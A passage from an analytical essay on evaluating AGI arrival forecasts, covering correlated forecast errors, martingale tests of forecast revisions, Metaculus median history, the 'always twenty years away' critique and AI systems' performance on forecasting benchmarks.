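| 0.3 | 3.1 |
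| 0.5 | 2.0 |

Asking more questions adds little information when the questions are correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, a thousand questions provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. The true correlation is uncertain but probably not small, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the six milestones that arrived soon after the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts gave the actual results on three AI benchmarks and the mathematics olympiad about 2.8 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally beforehand should now favour the experts by 2.8⁴, or about 61 to 1, if the four results were independent, but by only 2.8 to 1 if they amount to a single result.

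The experts had also given a 45.5% probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters had given 20.5%. Weighting these probabilities by her trust in each group gives the following.

| How she treats the four results | Trust in the experts | Chance of affirmation by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50% | 33% |
| As one result | 74% | 39% |
| As four independent results | 98% | 45% |

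Even on the most generous assumption, the experts' better record moves her answer by 12 percentage points. It cannot raise her answer above 45.5%, because the experts themselves thought Bostrom probably would not have affirmed AGI by then. The calculation also assumes that a group that was right about benchmarks is equally likely to be right about whether Bostrom would affirm AGI, and the AI Digest results give some reason to doubt that.

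Adding questions on other subjects, such as the XPT's questions on climate technology, would make the forecast errors more independent of each other, but those questions are less relevant to AGI.

Forecasters' errors are also correlated with one another. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so a mistake can spread through all of them.

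Counting years instead of questions gives a more realistic idea of the evidence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If a year's forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, four low years in a row would have a 1 in 16 chance. That is decent evidence of a bias, though much weaker than a list of dozens of missed questions makes it look. (For the AI Digest group, 2025 was not clearly such a year.)

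Correcting for the bias would make a late date earlier, but not very early. The median forecast for AGI from the superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was 2047, if it comes this century. If progress towards AGI were always one and a half times as fast as they expected, the wait would be 14 years instead of 21, which would move the date to 2040.

### How a coherent forecast should move

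Forecasters' revisions offer another test, which we can apply before AGI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If she expects to say 60% on average next year, she should say 60% now. News may raise or lower her probability for a fixed date, but she should not expect it to move in either direction on average.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) applies the idea to whole distributions by tracking the probability a forecast assigns to values below a threshold. For arrival dates, this is the probability of arrival by a chosen year.

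The median year behaves differently. At the start of 2027, a forecaster might spread her probability evenly over the next twenty years, with 5% for each year from 2027 to 2046. Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest remaining year, and she rescales the other probabilities to total 100%.

| Date, with no AGI so far | Median | Remaining wait | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
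| Start of 2027 | End of 2036 | 10 years | 50% |
| Start of 2032 | Mid-2039 | 7.5 years | 33% |
| Start of 2037 | End of 2041 | 5 years | 0% |

Her median moves later although she has learned only that AGI has not arrived. Her probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 50% to 33% over the first five years. This does not break the rule, because at the start she also gave a 25% chance to AGI arriving in those years, which would have raised her probability to 100%. The average over both cases is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3%, or 50%, which is where she started.

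How quickly her median date should move later depends on the chance she gives AGI of arriving each year, if it has not arrived already. With the even spread above, the median moves half a year later for every year that passes. If she instead thinks the chance is a constant 4% a year, her median is always about 17 years away, so it moves a full year later each year.

The median date recedes even faster if the forecaster doesn't know the annual chance and has to learn it from failures. Epoch AI describes a model that treats each calendar year as one attempt to build AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each time. The forecaster chooses a probability for the first attempt and a number that controls how quickly failures lower her estimate. In a simple version that starts at 1 in 50, the chance of success after n failed years is 1 in (50 + n). The median wait starts at 49 years and grows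 by one year with each failure, so the median date moves two years later for every year that passes without AGI.

A median that stays at the same date for several years, like Shane Legg's 2028, therefore reflects encouraging news, and one that moves earlier reflects a lot of it.

A forecaster can also revise too much. Foster and Stine show that the initial forecast determines what the squared changes in a forecast should add up to. For a yes-or-no question with a starting probability of p, the total should be p(1 − p) on average by the time the answer is known. If the starting probability is 30%, that is 0.21. A forecaster who starts there and changes her forecast by 20 percentage points ten times has already reached 0.40, which suggests that she overreacts to news.

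A forecaster can pass these tests and still be wrong. For example, someone who gives AGI the same 4% chance every year, whatever happens in AI, will never show a predictable drift.

### What the actual revisions look like

Metaculus has the longest series of dates for AGI. 80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast was 50 years away as recently as 2020 and was 2031 in December 2024. The page for Barnett's question on general AI showed October 2033 in October 2025, and a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 showed April 2033.

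| When | Median for general AI | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 years |
| October 2022 | 2040 | 18 years |
| December 2024 | 2031 | 6 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 years |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |

A coherent forecaster could have moved its median date for AGI from 2070 to 2033, so the shift does not show that the first forecast was bad. Suppose the crowd in 2020 gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 50 years, and the same chance of arriving in each year if it had not already. It would then have put the chance of AGI by 2033 at about 16.5%. By early 2026, it put that chance at about 50%.

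If the crowd is calibrated, the event should happen in half of the cases where its probability climbs to 50%. A 16.5% forecast of AGI by 2033 therefore had at most a 16.5/50 chance, or about one in three, of reaching 50%, because otherwise AGI would arrive by 2033 more than 16.5% of the time. An outcome with a one-in-three chance is not strong evidence that the crowd is poorly calibrated.

The starting figure is also uncertain. Users discussing the question in 2022 said its median was about 2032 when it opened in August 2020 and 2047 in October 2021. Measured from 2032, the median moved later and then earlier again, and by early 2026 it was close to where it started.

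The crowd's membership also changed. In spring 2022 the median forecast moved about six years earlier, and over roughly the same month the number of forecasters rose by a quarter, from 284 to 354. Newcomers who expect early dates can make the median earlier even if nobody revises a forecast, and the test applies only to people who revise theirs.

Forecasters may have overreacted on Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI. The Decoder reports that the median forecast fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. By mid-2026, the January date had passed and the median was September 2027, but one missed median is weak evidence of overreaction.

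In the LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people twice about AI's likely importance in 2040, so changes in membership can't explain any change in the answers. Respondents rated AI's importance rather than giving dates for AGI. Because 2040 is a fixed date, their expected rating should not have drifted predictably up or down.

Ratings of AI's expected impact rose overall in both groups, by about twice as much among superforecasters as among experts. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, as the most likely outcome. By spring 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century". Across all participants, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

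One rise in the superforecasters' estimates may only mean that AI did better than expected in those nine months. A second and third rise would be more worrying. If superforecasters keep moving towards the experts' current estimates, anyone can predict their next revision, and they should make it now.

Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The reversal counts in their favour on the drift test. They also had a good reason to choose later dates, because progress in 2025 had fallen behind their *AI 2027* scenario. However, in 2026 they decided to base their forecasts on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. They had previously been unclear about this, so the new assumption may explain some of the change in dates.

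Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. In 2025, Metaculus's users and Peter Wildeford, a highly ranked forecaster, moved their forecasts to later dates, while Todd moved his to an earlier one. In one collection of individual AGI forecasts, everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. These forecasters were all watching the same few companies and often reading each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

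AI researchers' forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. This shift is hard to separate from the release of ChatGPT, which could have led both the surveyed researchers and the online crowd to forecast earlier dates.

### Always twenty years away?

Sceptics have long objected that experts always say human-level AI is about twenty years away, whatever the evidence. If so, forecasters' accuracy on next year's benchmarks would be no reason to trust their arrival dates, because they would not have based those dates on an assessment of progress.

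The usual source is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), which analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' figure only "weak evidence" of a preference for that range.

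They rejected a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their best-known conclusion, that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than a model or an argument. An AI researcher who explained his reasoning could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, but Sarma and colleagues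 still repeated the original conclusion in 2026.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what the predictors did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. The peak also looks less sharp than in the original analysis, where 36% of all predictions fell within a ten-year band. Here the same share spans roughly fifteen years.

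AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a further cleaning that removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar predicted waits, and the correlation between a prediction's date and its predicted wait was only 0.13. But most of these predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for waits to change. The six made before 1980 all had waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. That had a 1.6% probability of happening by chance, so early predictors do seem to have been more optimistic.

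Even if forecasts always put AGI the same number of years away, that would not prove that forecasters ignored the evidence. Someone who thinks the annual chance of AGI is between about 2.7% and 4.5%, and never revises that estimate, will always give a median 15 to 25 years away. She would be wrong only if the years without AGI, or the progress made in them, should have changed her estimate.

The comparison with failed predictions is even weaker. By 2012, 15 predicted dates had passed without human-level AI, and those predictions had expected waits similar to the others. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it expected a wait of less than 42 years, so looking only at failed predictions favors short waits. The failures show that past optimists were wrong, but not that today's forecasters reason as they did.

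AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to announce them. This difference bears more directly on company leaders. However, the groups were only roughly matched, and about half of the surveys showed no clear difference.

Recent forecasts do not fit the twenty-year rule well. On Metaculus, the forecast wait fell from 18 years in late 2022 to about four in mid-2026, a much larger drop than the passage of time alone would explain. Older forecasts that followed the rule may still turn out to be right, since a person who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037.

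### Machines as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many ordinary questions, so one option is to ask them when AGI will arrive.

The claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters rests largely on ForecastBench, an ongoing test. Some of its questions are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind drew level with superforecasters in July 2026. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which more often require judgement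 about unusual events.

The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison because the machines keep improving while the human data stays fixed. The institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Scores on the market questions are also hard to interpret because forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August did worse than that price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system could score very well by staying near the price, but this would prepare it poorly for forecasting AGI's arrival, because the long-dated markets on that question are thin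 and their prices unreliable.

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by comparing people and machines on the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. That gap could easily be due to chance, and it was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In Metaculus's public summer competition, which included both people and bots, de Neufville counted five AI agents among the top ten in August, including the leader.

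These results are strong evidence that machines can forecast events over weeks or months, but machines have underestimated AI progress, as people have. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters said in summer 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one on 8 September, which gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that forecasters have any special problem with AI, and 5% events do sometimes happen. But this error followed several years of errors in the same direction.

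AI systems that make forecasts learn from human writing and often search the web for current opinion, so they may repeat human errors about AI. If they do, their agreement with the Metaculus median on when AGI will arrive adds little independent evidence for that date.

AI forecasters have also struggled with conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a particular party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and experts told Alexander that it probably still trails the best superforecasters. Many forecasts of arrival dates are conditional. LEAP's assumes AGI before 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumes no deliberate slowdown.

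The institute is testing conditional forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare the full range of outcomes with the forecast. They can't replay the real world this way, and a game is much simpler, but the experiment could at least show whether forecasters who are good at ordinary questions are also good at harder kinds.

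Researchers could test a model's twenty-year forecasts without waiting twenty years, which they can't do with people. A model trained only on text written before 2005 could forecast technology up to 2025, and researchers could score hundreds of its predictions in an afternoon. They would have to keep later information out of the training text, and the model might be weaker because it was trained on less text. The results would still be direct evidence about forecasting over decades. The same model could also forecast 2006 and 2007, to show whether accuracy over one or two years predicts accuracy over twenty.
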